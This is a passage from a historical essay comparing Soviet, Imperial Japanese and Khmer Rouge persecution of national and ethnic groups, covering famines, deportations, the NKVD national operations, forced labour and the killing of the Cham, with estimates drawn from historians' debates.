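Historians agree that Stalin's policies caused the famine, but they disagree about whether he aimed it at Ukrainians. The strongest evidence that he did comes from the second half of 1932. When officials in dozens of Ukrainian districts called the grain quotas unrealistic, Stalin wrote to Lazar Kaganovich, a close deputy, that the Ukrainian party contained Polish agents and that "we may lose Ukraine". On 14 December the Politburo blamed missed quotas in Ukraine and the neighbouring North Caucasus on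 nationalists who had supposedly used the promotion of the Ukrainian language as cover. The police deported about 60,000 Cossacks from the Kuban, a region of the North Caucasus where many people spoke Ukrainian. In January 1933 Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban in search of food.

Anne Applebaum and other historians conclude that Stalin turned a general famine into an attack on the Ukrainian nation. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that he caused the famine through reckless policy but did not intend it. They point out that Moscow lowered Ukraine's quotas several times and released about 320,000 tonnes of grain as food aid in the first half of 1933. But the Soviet Union also exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain in 1932. That would have fed more than 8 million people for a year at the 200 kilograms per person that German planners allowed.

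The economists Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian found that, other things being equal, more people died in districts where a larger share of the population was Ukrainian, including districts outside the Ukrainian republic. They roughly calculate that bias against Ukrainians could account for up to 92 percent of the famine deaths in Ukraine. Bad weather and the decisions of Ukraine's own government do not easily explain the pattern across districts. It shows that policy fell harder on Ukrainians, but it cannot establish Stalin's motive, since he may have distrusted them because they resisted collectivisation more.

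Part of the dispute is over the word "genocide". The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers attempts to destroy national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but not classes. The historian Norman Naimark wants a broader concept that would cover more of Stalin's crimes. *Reinterpreting "genocide"*, a review in Baltic Worlds, questions his reasons. For outsiders, the legal category matters less than what the ruler wanted. In Backe's Hunger Plan, mass starvation was the means of freeing grain, while Stalin wanted grain and obedience and was willing to let millions die to get them.

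The Kazakhs suffered a higher death rate than the Ukrainians, but Stalin does not seem to have suspected them of a comparable national conspiracy, so their deaths look more like the result of indifference than of hostility.

### How nationality became grounds for suspicion

Between 1935 and 1938, Soviet leaders carried out what Martin calls ethnic cleansing, the forced removal of an ethnically defined population from a territory, against at least nine nationalities. During the same years they continued to build up schools and newspapers for most other nationalities. States that expel minorities usually want a single-nation state, and Martin set out to explain why Soviet leaders did so without having that goal.

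His explanation begins with the generous policy of the 1920s, which gave each people its own territory. This tied land to nationality, and people began telling neighbours of other nationalities to go back to their own republics. Hostility was strongest where a minority had also been richer or poorer than its neighbours under the tsars. During collectivisation, local activists treated whole German and Polish villages as kulak villages. According to a rhyme of the time, any Pole must be a kulak.

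The victims included minorities who were supposed to advertise Soviet life to their relatives abroad, and many of them tried to leave. In the autumn of 1929, thousands of ethnic Germans gathered in the suburbs of Moscow to demand exit visas, and foreign newspapers reported what they said about conditions in their villages. The government let 5,461 of them go and sent 9,730 back. A few months later, crowds of up to 2,000 Poles marched towards the Polish border.

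Martin uses the term "Soviet xenophobia" for the leaders' fear of foreign capitalist governments, which came from their ideology and not from Russian dislike of foreigners. This fear made them worry that ties across the border, which could spread Soviet influence abroad, could also let in Polish or German influence. The Ukrainian crisis of 1932–33 persuaded Stalin that foreign influence was entering this way, and Hitler's rise to power in 1933 increased the fear. In 1935 and 1936 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, deported about half of the Germans and Poles in Ukraine's border regions and about 30 percent of the Finns around Leningrad.

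In August 1937 Stalin ordered the removal of Koreans from districts near the border with Japanese-ruled Korea. Within weeks the order covered every Korean in the Soviet Far East. A senior NKVD official argued that the few thousand who remained would be dangerous, because they had close relatives among the deported and would resent what had happened. By late October the police had moved 171,781 people, including loyal Communists, to Central Asia. Even then, officials moved a Korean newspaper and a teacher-training college with them and opened Korean schools there.

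Two pieces of evidence fit Martin's account poorly. Andrej Savin's *Ethnisierung des Stalinismus?* quotes secret-police papers from 1924 and 1925 that already describe the whole German minority as a natural base for German spies. The suspicion therefore predates the failures that Martin thinks produced it, although those failures may explain why Stalin acted on it when he did. Martin's theory also fits the peoples of the North Caucasus less well, since the Chechens, for example, had no nation-state across the border. He explains their later deportation by a history of local ethnic conflict, but concedes that nearby Dagestan had plenty of conflict without deportations, and that Stalin deported all the Kalmyks despite little conflict there.

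### The national operations of 1937–38

During the Great Terror, a campaign of mass arrests and executions in 1937 and 1938, the NKVD ran a series of "national operations" against minorities with ties to foreign countries. The first large one was against Poles. Its order of 11 August 1937 described a network of agents run by the Polish Military Organisation, a real underground group that had stopped working in Ukraine in 1921. The order targeted Polish political refugees and active nationalists in Polish districts. In October the NKVD added everyone with links to a Polish consulate, and by 1938 it was arresting some people simply for being Polish.

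Similar operations followed against Germans, Latvians, Finns, Greeks, Estonians, Iranians and others. In all the national operations together, the NKVD convicted 335,513 people and sentenced 247,157 of them, or 73.7 percent, to death. In the largest operation of the Terror, against former kulaks, criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements", it executed about half of those convicted. Moscow set quotas for executions in the kulak operation but not in the national ones. Martin thinks this may be one reason why the national operations had a higher rate of death sentences. Officials in Moscow had to approve each death sentence, but this was little more than a formality.

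The Polish operation alone had 139,835 victims, of whom the NKVD shot about 111,000. Poles were also among the victims of the other operations, and Martin reports that the police arrested between 118,000 and 123,000 Poles in all. That was nearly one in five of the roughly 636,000 Poles, including children, counted in the 1937 Soviet census. In and around Leningrad, the number of Poles executed between August and October 1937 was 22 times what their share of the population would predict, while Russians and Jews were executed at below-average rates.

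Many of the victims were Polish and German Communists who had fled to Moscow because they believed in the cause. The police began arresting them in large numbers in 1936. The Comintern dissolved the Polish Communist Party in 1938, after the NKVD had killed most of its leaders. Their foreign origins and contacts made these people suspects, although they should have been the safest of all outsiders under a system open to anyone who accepted its beliefs.

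The NKVD did not choose its targets by nationality alone. In Belarus, Poles made up only 43 percent of those arrested in the Polish operation. A slightly larger share were Belarusians, many of them probably Catholics who had once described themselves as Polish. Another operation targeted the *kharbintsy*, railway workers who had returned from the Chinese city of Harbin, most of whom were ethnic Russians. Martin takes this as strong evidence that the regime feared foreign connections rather than foreign ancestry.

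Savin studied how the German operation worked in Siberia. In cities, arms factories and places where Germans lived scattered among others, the police arrested people because they were German. In districts full of German villages they could not arrest everyone, so they chose former kulaks, clergy, people with criminal records, and people who had tried to emigrate or had accepted food parcels from Germany during the famine. He finds only an inconsistent tendency towards persecution by nationality. A German's past could therefore sometimes lower his risk, but by 1937 he had little chance to change it.

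### The deported peoples

After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government deported about 1.2 million of its own ethnic Germans to Siberia and Central Asia. In 1943 and 1944, as the German army retreated, the NKVD removed about a million more people from the North Caucasus, Crimea and southern Georgia. According to James von Geldern's *Deportation of Minorities*, these were Chechens, Ingush, Karachai, Balkars, Kalmyks, Meskhetian Turks and Crimean Tatars, who were officially charged with collective treason for collaborating with the Germans.

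Some members of most of these peoples had collaborated with the Germans, as had many Russians and Ukrainians. The charge of collaboration was weakest against the Chechens. The Jamestown Foundation's *Remembering the 1944 Deportation* points out that the German advance stopped at Mozdok, in North Ossetia, and never reached Chechnya. In February 1944 soldiers loaded almost 400,000 Chechens into cattle cars within a few days, with three days' food for a journey of two or three weeks.

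The survivors lived in "special settlements", which the online encyclopedia EHNE's *Repressed peoples in the Soviet Union* describes as almost a prison-camp system. They could not leave without permission and had to do whatever work the police assigned. According to the NKVD's own records, roughly 24 percent of the people deported from the North Caucasus had died by 1948, along with 20 percent of those from Crimea, 17 percent of the Kalmyks and 15 percent of those from Georgia. These counts probably miss some deaths, especially in the first months. In a 1960s survey, Crimean Tatar activists put their people's losses at 46 percent.

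Members of deported nationalities could not escape the special settlements by proving their loyalty. Eric Weitz notes in *Racial Politics without the Concept of Race* (2002) that in March 1949 the settlements still held about 63,000 former Red Army soldiers, including 33,615 Germans, 8,995 Crimean Tatars and 4,248 Chechens. Their position was like that of Jewish veterans under the Nuremberg Laws.

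The Soviet state did not try to kill all the members of the peoples it deported, and it eventually released most of them. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, allowed the Chechens, Ingush, Balkars, Karachai and Kalmyks to return in 1957. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Exile and the empire* (2024) calls this only a partial rehabilitation, because they did not get all their property and rights back and Moscow redrew the borders of their territories. The 1959 census counted slightly more Chechens than the 1939 census.

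Germans, Crimean Tatars and Meskhetian Turks had to wait much longer to go home, and many never did. The Soviet state expelled the Germans and subjected them to forced labour, then to something close to forced assimilation. They lost their schools and their republic on the Volga, and most of their grandchildren grew up speaking Russian. According to *Deportation and Destruction Soviet Germans*, about 1.6 million of the country's 2 million ethnic Germans emigrated to Germany between 1987 and 1997.

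### Was this racial politics?

Weitz argues that the Soviet government came to treat some nationalities as something like hereditary enemies. Its leaders rejected racial theory, but especially between 1937 and 1953 they attributed fixed traits to certain peoples, assumed that every member had them, and treated parents as passing them on to their children. He considers this racial politics even if nobody involved uses the concept of race. If he is right, the Soviet Union had closed its membership to those nationalities without changing its official doctrine.

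Hirsch disagrees, arguing in Weitz, Hirsch and colleagues' *Discussion of Eric D. Weitz's "Racial Politics without the Concept of Race"* that the Soviet regime had a well-developed idea of race but chose not to act on it. The Nazis tried to change society by changing its racial make-up, whereas the Soviets tried to build socialism by changing how classes and nations thought. The historian J. Otto Pohl (2012) quotes her view that Soviet officials saw nationalities, like classes, as "sociohistorical groups with a shared consciousness". Deportation was supposed to break up that consciousness, though the people themselves could survive it.

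Pohl, who writes about the deported peoples, thinks the difference between cultural and biological justifications was trivial in practice. In *More on why Hirsch is wrong*, he compares the Soviet Union with apartheid South Africa, whose defenders also learned to justify separation by culture and history instead of biology. He considers a state racist if it attributes bad traits to everyone of a certain ancestry and treats those traits as permanent. This is a fair criticism of a definition that would make Nazi Germany almost the only racist state in history, but it doesn't show whether cultural and biological racism lead to the same number of deaths.

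Amir Weiner, another participant in the discussion, has the strongest evidence on that point. He observes that the Soviet state could have run death camps, but it never tried to exterminate an entire people and never stopped celebrating its many nationalities. Weitz can answer with Weiner's own book on the aftermath of the war, which says that the Soviet press had come to portray Jews in unambiguously racial terms. Stalin's campaign against "rootless cosmopolitans" also fits Martin's theory, because it began soon after Israel was founded in 1948, when Soviet Jews could newly be suspected of serving a foreign state.

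The anthropologist Alaina Lemon (2002), in *Without a "Concept"?*, asks how soldiers knew whom to deport. They might have relied on papers, accent, appearance or gossip, and each method implies a different idea of nationality. Some elderly Roma told her that soldiers had moved them because their papers said "Hungarian", so in their case the document mattered more than descent. From 1938, however, officials recorded people's nationality based on that of their parents, and people could not simply choose another. Qalam's *The National Question and the 'Friendship of the Peoples'* describes how this passport entry could be enough to have someone deported.

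Hirsch and Weitz may both be right about different things. An individual Chechen in 1944 had no way to regain full membership in Soviet society, but the government could reverse its exclusion of the Chechens as a people, and Khrushchev did so while claiming to return to Lenin's principles. A Nazi government could not have restored Jews' citizenship without abandoning the regime's central idea. Still, Soviet doctrine alone did not free the deportees, who were released because Stalin died. In 1948 his government had declared their exile permanent and made escape punishable by 20 years' hard labour.

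### Two occupations of Poland

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and the Soviet Union followed on 17 September, as they had secretly agreed. Each ruled half of the country for the next 21 months and set about destroying the Polish state and the people who might rebuild it.

| | German zone, 1939–41 | Soviet zone, 1939–41 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 22 million | About 13 million |
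| Main targets | Educated Poles, Jews, psychiatric patients | Officers, police, landowners, officials, refugees |
| Basis for choosing them | Descent, with education and influence deciding which Poles to kill first | Class, occupation and political record |
| Killings | About 50,000 people in the first months and about 6,500 in spring 1940 | About 22,000 in the Katyn killings; at least 10,000 prisoners in June 1941 |
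| Other deaths | More than 20,000 in the Warsaw and Łódź ghettos by mid-1941 | Many thousands during and after deportation |
| Forced removal | Several hundred thousand people, mostly to the rest of occupied Poland | About 320,000 people, to Siberia, Kazakhstan and the far north |

On 5 March 1940 the Politburo approved a proposal by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, to shoot Polish prisoners of war and other detainees. The NKVD killed about 22,000 of them that spring at several sites. The killings are known as the Katyn massacre, after the forest near Smolensk where German troops found some of the graves in 1943. Many of the dead were reserve officers who had been teachers, doctors or lawyers in civilian life. The Germans were shooting much the same sort of people in the part of Poland they occupied.

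Beria called the prisoners incorrigible enemies of Soviet power and noted that more than 97 percent of those in the camps were Polish. The NKVD spared 395 prisoners, some because they seemed willing to cooperate and others because they had useful information or foreigners had asked about them. Class and nationality are hard to separate here, since most officers and landowners in eastern Poland were Poles. Martin makes the same point about the deportations from the annexed lands. The police chose landlords, policemen, teachers and politicians as class enemies, and Poles were overrepresented because they held so many of those positions.

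Ordinary Ukrainians and Belarusians in the Soviet zone could expect schools in their own languages and land from the great estates, at least at first. Jews could hold jobs that Polish governments had kept them out of. But in June 1940 the NKVD deported nearly 80,000 refugees from the German zone, most of them Jews, after many had refused Soviet citizenship. Conditions in exile were terrible, but most of those refugees survived the war, while the Germans murdered the great majority of the Jews who had stayed behind.

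Before the Soviet archives opened, the historian Jan Gross estimated that in these two years the Soviets had killed, or driven to their deaths, three or four times as many people as the Germans had, from a population half the size. He relied on reports of more than a million deportees. The NKVD's records show about a third of that number, so his ratio was much too high. The two death tolls were probably of the same order of magnitude, and the Soviet death rate may well have been higher.

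Comparing the early German and Soviet occupations of Poland is a poor guide to what each regime would have done with more time. Germany had not yet begun the systematic murder of the Jews or carried out most of its settlement plans, while the Soviet Union was doing all at once in eastern Poland what it had spread over twenty years at home. The Soviet Union annexed its zone and made the inhabitants Soviet citizens, so it had some use for those who would submit, whereas the Germans wanted much of their territory without its people. By the end of 1941, the deadliest part of Soviet rule over Poles was mostly over, but the deadliest part of German rule was just beginning.

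### Eastern Europe after 1945

By the end of the war the Red Army occupied most of eastern Europe, and by 1949 governments loyal to Moscow ruled Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and East Germany. Moscow's treatment of these countries is better evidence of how a universalist autocracy treats foreign nations it controls than its treatment of peoples inside the Soviet Union.

Soviet soldiers first took revenge on Germans, raping at least several hundred thousand women and perhaps as many as two million. Between 12 and 14 million Germans fled or lost their homes across eastern Europe, as Poland and Czechoslovakia expelled people because of their nationality, with Stalin's support. The United States and Britain approved the transfers from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary at the Potsdam conference in 1945, so expulsion on this scale did not require either kind of autocracy.

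The police in each country, with Soviet advisers, then began purges, arresting opponents, clergy and landowners first and Communists later. Hungary hanged its former interior minister, László Rajk, in 1949. In 1952, a Prague court tried 14 leading Communists, 11 of them of Jewish origin, and sentenced 11 of the 14 to death. Soviet troops crushed a Hungarian revolt against the system in 1956. About 2,500 Hungarians died and 200,000 fled. Far more people died in the Soviet war in Afghanistan (1979–89), where estimates of civilian deaths range from half a million to two million.

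Moscow also extracted wealth from eastern Europe. Soviet teams dismantled perhaps 30 percent of East Germany's industrial capacity and shipped it east, along with goods from current production, until the end of 1953. Moscow made Poland sell it coal at a small fraction of the world price. The economist Paul Marer put the total transfer from eastern Europe in the first postwar decade at about $14 billion, close to what the United States gave western Europe under the Marshall Plan in the same period.

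Even so, the nations survived. Poles, Hungarians and Czechs kept their languages, universities and national borders, and Poland's population rose from about 24 million in 1946 to about 35 million in 1980. Under the Nazi plans, most Poles would have lost at least their homes. On the scale of fates, the satellite states had subordinate status, because their people had no vote on who governed them.

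Fear of the United States may explain some of this restraint, but not the restraint inside the Soviet Union, where nobody could have stopped Stalin or his successors from closing every Georgian or Uzbek school. They promoted Russian more and more strongly but left the other languages in place. The annexed Baltic countries came under greater pressure. In March 1949 alone, the police deported more than 90,000 people from them. Russian speakers also moved in to work in new factories, and Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52 percent in 1989.

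The flow of wealth may later have reversed. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous argued in 1983 that the Soviet Union had given its satellites an implicit subsidy worth tens of billions of dollars, most of it after world oil prices rose in 1973. The Soviet Union sold them oil and raw materials for less than it could have earned in the West, and in return accepted machinery that Western buyers would have taken only at a steep discount.

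Suppose that Moscow sent Hungary oil worth $100 on the world market in exchange for buses that would have sold for $30 in the West. The subsidy would be $70, but only $40 if the buses could have sold for $60. Most of the dispute is about the value of such manufactured goods. Kazimierz Poznański argued that Marrese and Vaňous had discounted the value of east European machinery too heavily. Franklyn Holzman objected that prices inside any closed trading bloc differ from world prices, so a gap between them need not be a subsidy.

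Even if the subsidy was real, the satellites could still have lost heavily from the arrangement as a whole. Hungary built those buses because Moscow had cut it off from Western markets and pressed it to adopt a planned economy. A fair account would compare the cheap oil with what Hungary might have earned as a free country. Neighbouring Austria, which stayed outside the bloc, grew much richer.

Marrese and Vaňous thought Moscow was paying for political loyalty and a military buffer against the West, which is an instrumental reason for treating foreigners tolerably rather than a kind one. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which had already given up control of the region, announced that its former satellites would have to pay world prices in hard currency from January 1991.

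## Imperial Japan's ranked order in Asia

Japan's wartime leaders said they were fighting to free all Asians from European rule, but they also said the Japanese were a superior people who should lead the rest. Their ideology resembled Soviet doctrine in addressing people far beyond the country's borders, and Nazi doctrine in ranking peoples by descent.

Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and in 1931 seized Manchuria, where it set up a puppet state, Manchukuo. It invaded the rest of China in 1937. In August 1940, when the army already dominated the government, the foreign minister announced a Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, a bloc of Asian countries under Japanese leadership. Over the next two years, Japanese forces overran Burma, Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia).

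Many people in the Western colonies that Japan invaded welcomed the Japanese. Ba Maw, the Burmese leader, told an assembly of Asian governments in Tokyo in November 1943 that his Asian blood had always called to other Asians. He later wrote of the "brutality, arrogance, and racial pretensions" of the Japanese. Dower quotes both statements in *War Without Mercy* (1986), a history of racism in the Pacific War, and argues that Japanese officials had meant other Asians to be subordinate from the start.

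### A family with one head

The clearest statement of this intention is *An Investigation of Global Policy with the Yamato Race as Nucleus*, which about 40 researchers at the Ministry of Health and Welfare completed in July 1943. "Yamato" is an old name for the Japanese. The researchers used the idea of "proper place" to reconcile Asia's liberation with Japanese supremacy. They described the peoples of Asia as a family with Japan permanently at its head, in which each member had duties suited to its abilities. "To treat those who are unequal unequally is to realize equality", they wrote. They compared treating peoples they considered less advanced as equals to teaching kindergarten children as if they were college students.

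*An Investigation of Global Policy with the Yamato Race as Nucleus*, a Japanese government report from 1943, accepted that the Japanese were descended from several peoples, but argued that these had long since merged into one stock and should not mix any further. It proposed that by 1950 about 12 million Japanese, a seventh of the nation, should live abroad as permanent settlers, including 3.1 million in Manchukuo, 2.7 million in Korea, and 2 million in Australia and New Zealand, which Japan had not conquered. The settlers were to live in separate towns, avoid marrying local people and send their children to school in Japan.

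This was about as many settlers as the most extreme version of Generalplan Ost provided for, but Dower found no Japanese policy of genocide. Most peoples would have been subordinate for as long as Japan could enforce it. Some would also have lost land, because nearly 8 million of the settlers were to farm.

The study probably had little influence. The ministry was weak and circulated only 100 copies, in secret, and few people running the war had time to read more than 3,000 pages. Dower values it because its authors had the leisure to spell out what busier officials took for granted.

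More powerful officials made similar plans. In March 1942 the navy ministry told its administrators to discourage manufacturing in the occupied south, which was to supply Japan with raw materials and buy Japanese goods. In May 1943 Japan's leaders secretly decided to keep Malaya and most of Indonesia as Japanese territory. The navy wrote its guidelines when Japan was winning, which counts against later apologists' argument that the demands of a losing war had spoiled Japan's generous aims.

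### Koreans and Taiwanese

Japan treated Korea and Taiwan differently from the countries it occupied later, because it meant to make their people Japanese. Forced assimilation became much harsher after 1937. Schools dropped Korean, officials made people worship at Shinto shrines, and in 1940 about 80 percent of Korean households registered Japanese-style names under heavy pressure. Colonial newspaper articles collected on the blog page *Even Dreams Must Be in Japanese* (2025) describe officials entering village homes to stick Japanese labels on household objects and ordering everyone under 55 into language classes. One official predicted in 1943 that Korean would eventually count as a mere local dialect, like that of Kyushu in southern Japan.

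This resembles open membership, and some Japanese thinkers meant it that way. *Intermarriage and Motherhood* (2022) describes a dispute between a "pure-blood" school, which feared that mixing would corrupt the Japanese, and a "mixed-blood" school, which did not. The colonial government in Korea encouraged marriages between Koreans and Japanese while the health ministry's researchers warned against them.

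Yosha Bunko's *Bibliographies and reviews* criticizes Dower's book for translating *minzoku* too freely as "race", when it can also mean a people or nation, and argues that Japanese domestic law did not define race or discriminate by it. The point about the law is fair, but the law did sort people by household register, which children inherited from their fathers. Koreans and Taiwanese were Japanese nationals on separate colonial registers, and could move to a register in Japan itself only through marriage or adoption. Speaking perfect Japanese, taking a Japanese name and worshipping the emperor did not change a Korean's register.

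Korean men living in Japan could vote after 1925, but Koreans in Korea could not. The government offered more political rights when it needed soldiers. It began conscripting Koreans in 1944, and in April 1945 it promised Korea 23 seats in parliament and Taiwan five, but the war ended before any election took place. That December Japan suspended the voting rights of Koreans and Taiwanese living in the country, and in 1952 it used the old household registers to decide who would lose Japanese nationality.

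Japan killed Koreans and Taiwanese mostly to crush resistance. The colonial government counted nearly 12,000 "bandits" killed in Taiwan between 1898 and 1902. When Koreans demonstrated for independence in 1919, the Japanese authorities recorded 553 deaths, while a Korean nationalist historian counted about 7,500.

After the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, police and mobs murdered Koreans amid rumours that they were poisoning wells and setting fires. Dower puts the dead at more than 6,000, close to Korean investigators' count. The government admitted to a few hundred. Japan was at peace and the victims had no army, so race hatred explains these deaths better than any military need. But the government had no general policy of killing Koreans, whose population grew from about 17 million in 1920 to 24 million in 1940.

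### The campaigns in north China

In July 1937 the emperor ordered Japanese troops to "chastise" Chinese forces around Beijing, according to the historical overview *The Nanking Atrocity*. The word fit the government's view of itself as the head of a family. China's armies did not submit, and by 1940 Communist guerrillas controlled much of the northern countryside.

After a large Communist offensive that autumn, the Japanese army began what the Chinese call the "Three Alls" campaigns: kill all, burn all, loot all. Soldiers destroyed villages, seized grain, drove people out of whole districts and surrounded other districts with trenches and walls. Their orders allowed them to kill any man between 15 and 60 they suspected of being an enemy.

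An online encyclopedia article, *Three Alls policy*, puts the civilian deaths at 2.47 to 3.18 million, while another version of the article lowers the minimum to 2 million. These totals appear to rest largely on counts by the Chinese Communists, who had an interest in high figures but had also governed many of the villages and were best placed to know who was missing.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) separately lists 5 million famine deaths in the provinces of Henan, Hebei and Shandong between 1937 and 1945. The causes include Japanese grain seizures and the floods that followed when China's government broke the Yellow River dikes in 1938 to stop the Japanese advance. Adding the two totals could count some deaths twice, since a villager who starved after soldiers took his grain could appear in both.

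The war against the guerrillas explains most of the deliberate killing. Guatemala's army massacred villagers for similar reasons. Japan had no plan to kill the Chinese who submitted, and tens of millions of them lived under Chinese governments that worked for the Japanese.

Dower also describes a contempt for the Chinese within army intelligence that led officers to badly underestimate how hard China would fight. Soldiers then took out their frustration on civilians. The underestimate fits Leader Maynard's argument that ideology distorts a ruler's judgment of what is prudent. A government with more respect for the Chinese might not have begun a war it could not finish.

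Descent alone could also make people suspects. After capturing Singapore in February 1942, the army rounded up the city's Chinese men to find those who had supported China's war effort, and shot many after only a cursory check. Japanese officers later admitted to about 5,000 killings, while Chinese residents put the number as high as 50,000. The army did not screen Malays or Indians in this way.

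### Conscripted labour

Japan's war economy needed far more workers than Japan had. Anzac Portal's *Rǒmusha beyond the railway*, an Australian government history, reports more than a million forced labourers in northern China between 1940 and 1942 alone, and almost a million Koreans taken to work in Japan between 1939 and 1945. In Indonesia the Japanese called such workers *rōmusha*, meaning labourers. According to van der Eng's *Missing millions* (2024), the occupiers conscripted at least 2.6 million people from Java, and at least 200,000 of them died. A 1947 United Nations report gave 300,000 deaths among half a million to a million labourers. The estimates differ partly because many men worked close to home for short periods and nobody kept complete records of those shipped overseas.

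The best-known project was a railway between Thailand and Burma. Anzac Portal's *Rǒmusha recruitment* estimates that about 200,000 Asian labourers worked on it alongside some 60,000 Allied prisoners of war, and that up to 90,000 of the labourers died. As many as 45 percent of the labourers, whom Japan claimed to be liberating, may therefore have died, compared with about a fifth of the prisoners.

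The Japanese badly needed the labourers and did not set out to kill them. The prisoners had their own officers and army doctors, who enforced hygiene and treated the sick as best they could, while many of the Asian labourers had neither. But the railway's commanders chose speed when they could have found doctors for the labourers or slowed the work. Pan-Asian slogans included Javanese labourers but gave them little protection, because the order behind the slogans ranked people by descent. The doctrine promised a labourer only his proper place and let the Japanese decide what that was, so it gave him no grounds for complaint.

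### Famine in Java and Vietnam

More Indonesians died of hunger than of forced labour. For decades the usual estimate was 4 million deaths, a figure Indonesia's foreign minister gave at the 1951 peace conference with Japan. Van der Eng traced it to Egbert de Vries, a Dutch economist who obtained Java's wartime records of births and deaths after leaving a Japanese detention camp in September 1945. De Vries calculated that the island had 2.45 million fewer people than expected, and guessed that the total might reach 3 or 4 million once he allowed for 1946. His figures were not a count of deaths, because they included babies who were never conceived when couples were starving or living apart.

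Van der Eng's *Mortality from the 1944-1945 famine in Java, Indonesia* (2024) estimates that there were 1.9 million excess deaths, almost 4 percent of Java's population, and 1.5 million missing births. Village officials had often failed to register babies who died young, so van der Eng corrected their records using birth and death rates reconstructed from the 1961 census. A later version lowers the estimate of deaths to 1.8 million. The estimate for 1945 is the least certain because it extrapolates from only two areas to the whole island. In one of them, Kendal, officials registered 56 deaths per 1,000 people that year. Before the war, health officers had investigated when the rate rose above 20. Huff's *Food and Famine in Southeast Asia* (2020) gives a higher estimate of 2.3 million deaths for Java.

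A drought in 1944 delayed the next harvest, but Japanese policy made the shortage much worse. The authorities forced farmers to sell quotas of rice far below the market price and paid them in paper money that was rapidly losing value, so farmers had little reason to grow more than they needed. Officials also banned unauthorised shipments of food between districts, which left crowded central Java unable to buy from areas with rice to spare.

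In January 1945 a committee of Indonesian advisers, chaired by the future president Sukarno, heard that deaths now exceeded births in parts of Java. It proposed paying farmers more and nationalising the rice mills, but did not press the Japanese military government for emergency relief.

Wartime misrule explains the famine on Java better than racial doctrine does. The rice went to troops, to prison camps and to towns full of Indonesians, and rations did not follow a ranking of peoples as they had in occupied Poland. Famine in Bengal, under British rule, killed about 2.1 million people in 1943 and 1944, a share of the population similar to Java's. Japan's commanders also neglected their own men. The World Peace Foundation lists 1.4 million Japanese soldiers who starved. Still, Java's farmers had no say in the system that took their rice, and the Japanese who ran it cared little whether the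 farmers lived.

Responsibility for the famine in northern Vietnam is more divided, since Japan left French colonial officials in charge there until March 1945. Typhoons ruined part of the 1944 crop. The French collected rice at low fixed prices, largely for the Japanese, who also made farmers grow fibre and oil crops on land that could have produced food. American bombing cut the routes that normally brought rice from the south, where power stations burned surplus grain as fuel. The French, the Japanese and the Americans could each have eased the famine, but all three put the war first.

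Gunn's *The Great Vietnamese Famine of 1944-45 Revisited* reports French estimates of 600,000 to 700,000 deaths and official Vietnamese figures of 1 to 2 million. Nobody made a full count at the time. The French had reason to understate the toll to limit their blame, and the Vietnamese Communists had reason to overstate it to strengthen their case against foreign rule. Many historians, including Huff, estimate about a million deaths.

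### What the nationalists gained

A few Japanese took the promise of liberation seriously. Major Fujiwara Iwaichi helped Indian prisoners of war form an army to fight the British, and Colonel Suzuki Keiji trained 30 young Burmese who became the core of Burma's own army. In Java the Japanese trained a local defence force of more than 35,000 men, many of whom later became officers in Indonesia's army. European rulers had rarely let their Asian subjects command troops.

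Japan also declared Burma and the Philippines independent in 1943, though its army kept the real power in both. Japan promised oil-rich Indonesia independence only in September 1944, more than a year after the secret decision to annex it. By then Japan was losing the war and needed local people to help resist an Allied landing. Japan made no such promise to Koreans or Taiwanese.

These concessions are therefore weak evidence of how a victorious Japan would have treated its neighbours. The Burmese army turned on the Japanese in March 1945. Sukarno declared Indonesia independent on 17 August, two days after Japan announced its surrender, and many of the men Japan had trained then fought the returning Dutch.

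## The Khmer Rouge and the killing of Vietnamese and Cham

Unlike Japan's wartime government, the Khmer Rouge had a doctrine that did not rank peoples by descent, yet they killed nearly all the ethnic Vietnamese who remained in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge, formally the Communist Party of Kampuchea, took their common name from the Khmer, who made up about nine-tenths of Cambodia's people. Under Pol Pot, they ruled from April 1975 until January 1979, called the country Democratic Kampuchea, and caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population.

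Soviet leaders also persecuted people by nationality while proclaiming the equality of nations, but they never tried to kill every member of a people. Democratic Kampuchea is therefore the hardest case to reconcile with the expectation that a universalist doctrine will keep outsiders alive.

### A society without differences

The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a UN-backed tribunal in Phnom Penh, later tried some of the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders. According to its *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018), the party's founders based it on Marxism-Leninism and wanted it free of the Vietnamese influence that had marked an earlier Indochina-wide communist party. Once in power, they tried to build an atheistic, uniform society by abolishing all differences of class, religion, culture and ethnicity.

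Unlike the Bolsheviks, who gave small nations their own schools, the Khmer Rouge wanted everyone to conform almost at once to the model of the Khmer peasant. Soldiers emptied the cities and put their inhabitants to work in the fields. Officials banned Buddhism, the religion of most Khmer, and forced monks to give up their robes. The leaders also showed little interest in spreading their revolution abroad, so Democratic Kampuchea's plans were much less universalist than the doctrine it had borrowed.

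The Cham, a Muslim people whose ancestors came from what is now Vietnam, suffered more than most under this policy. Officials burned Korans, closed mosques, and made the Cham eat pork, speak only Khmer and cut their hair like the Khmer. After two Cham communities on the Mekong rebelled in September and October 1975, the army moved the Cham from that part of the river and dispersed them among Khmer villages.

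Up to this point the policy was mostly forced assimilation, which left the Cham a way to survive. In 1977 and 1978, security forces began mass killings of Cham in at least two districts, on orders from the top of the party. At a security centre in Trea Village, guards checked whether each prisoner was Cham, executed those who were and spared the others, so even Cham who had assimilated could survive only if the guards mistook them for Khmer.

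### Death rates by group

Nobody counted the dead at the time, and Cambodia's last census before 1975 was in 1962. Estimates of deaths caused by Khmer Rouge rule range from 741,000 to 3.3 million. *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline, 2015) explains that both extremes are weak because the lowest comes from a calculation that did not separate people by age and sex, and the highest from a government survey that did not try to remove deaths reported twice.

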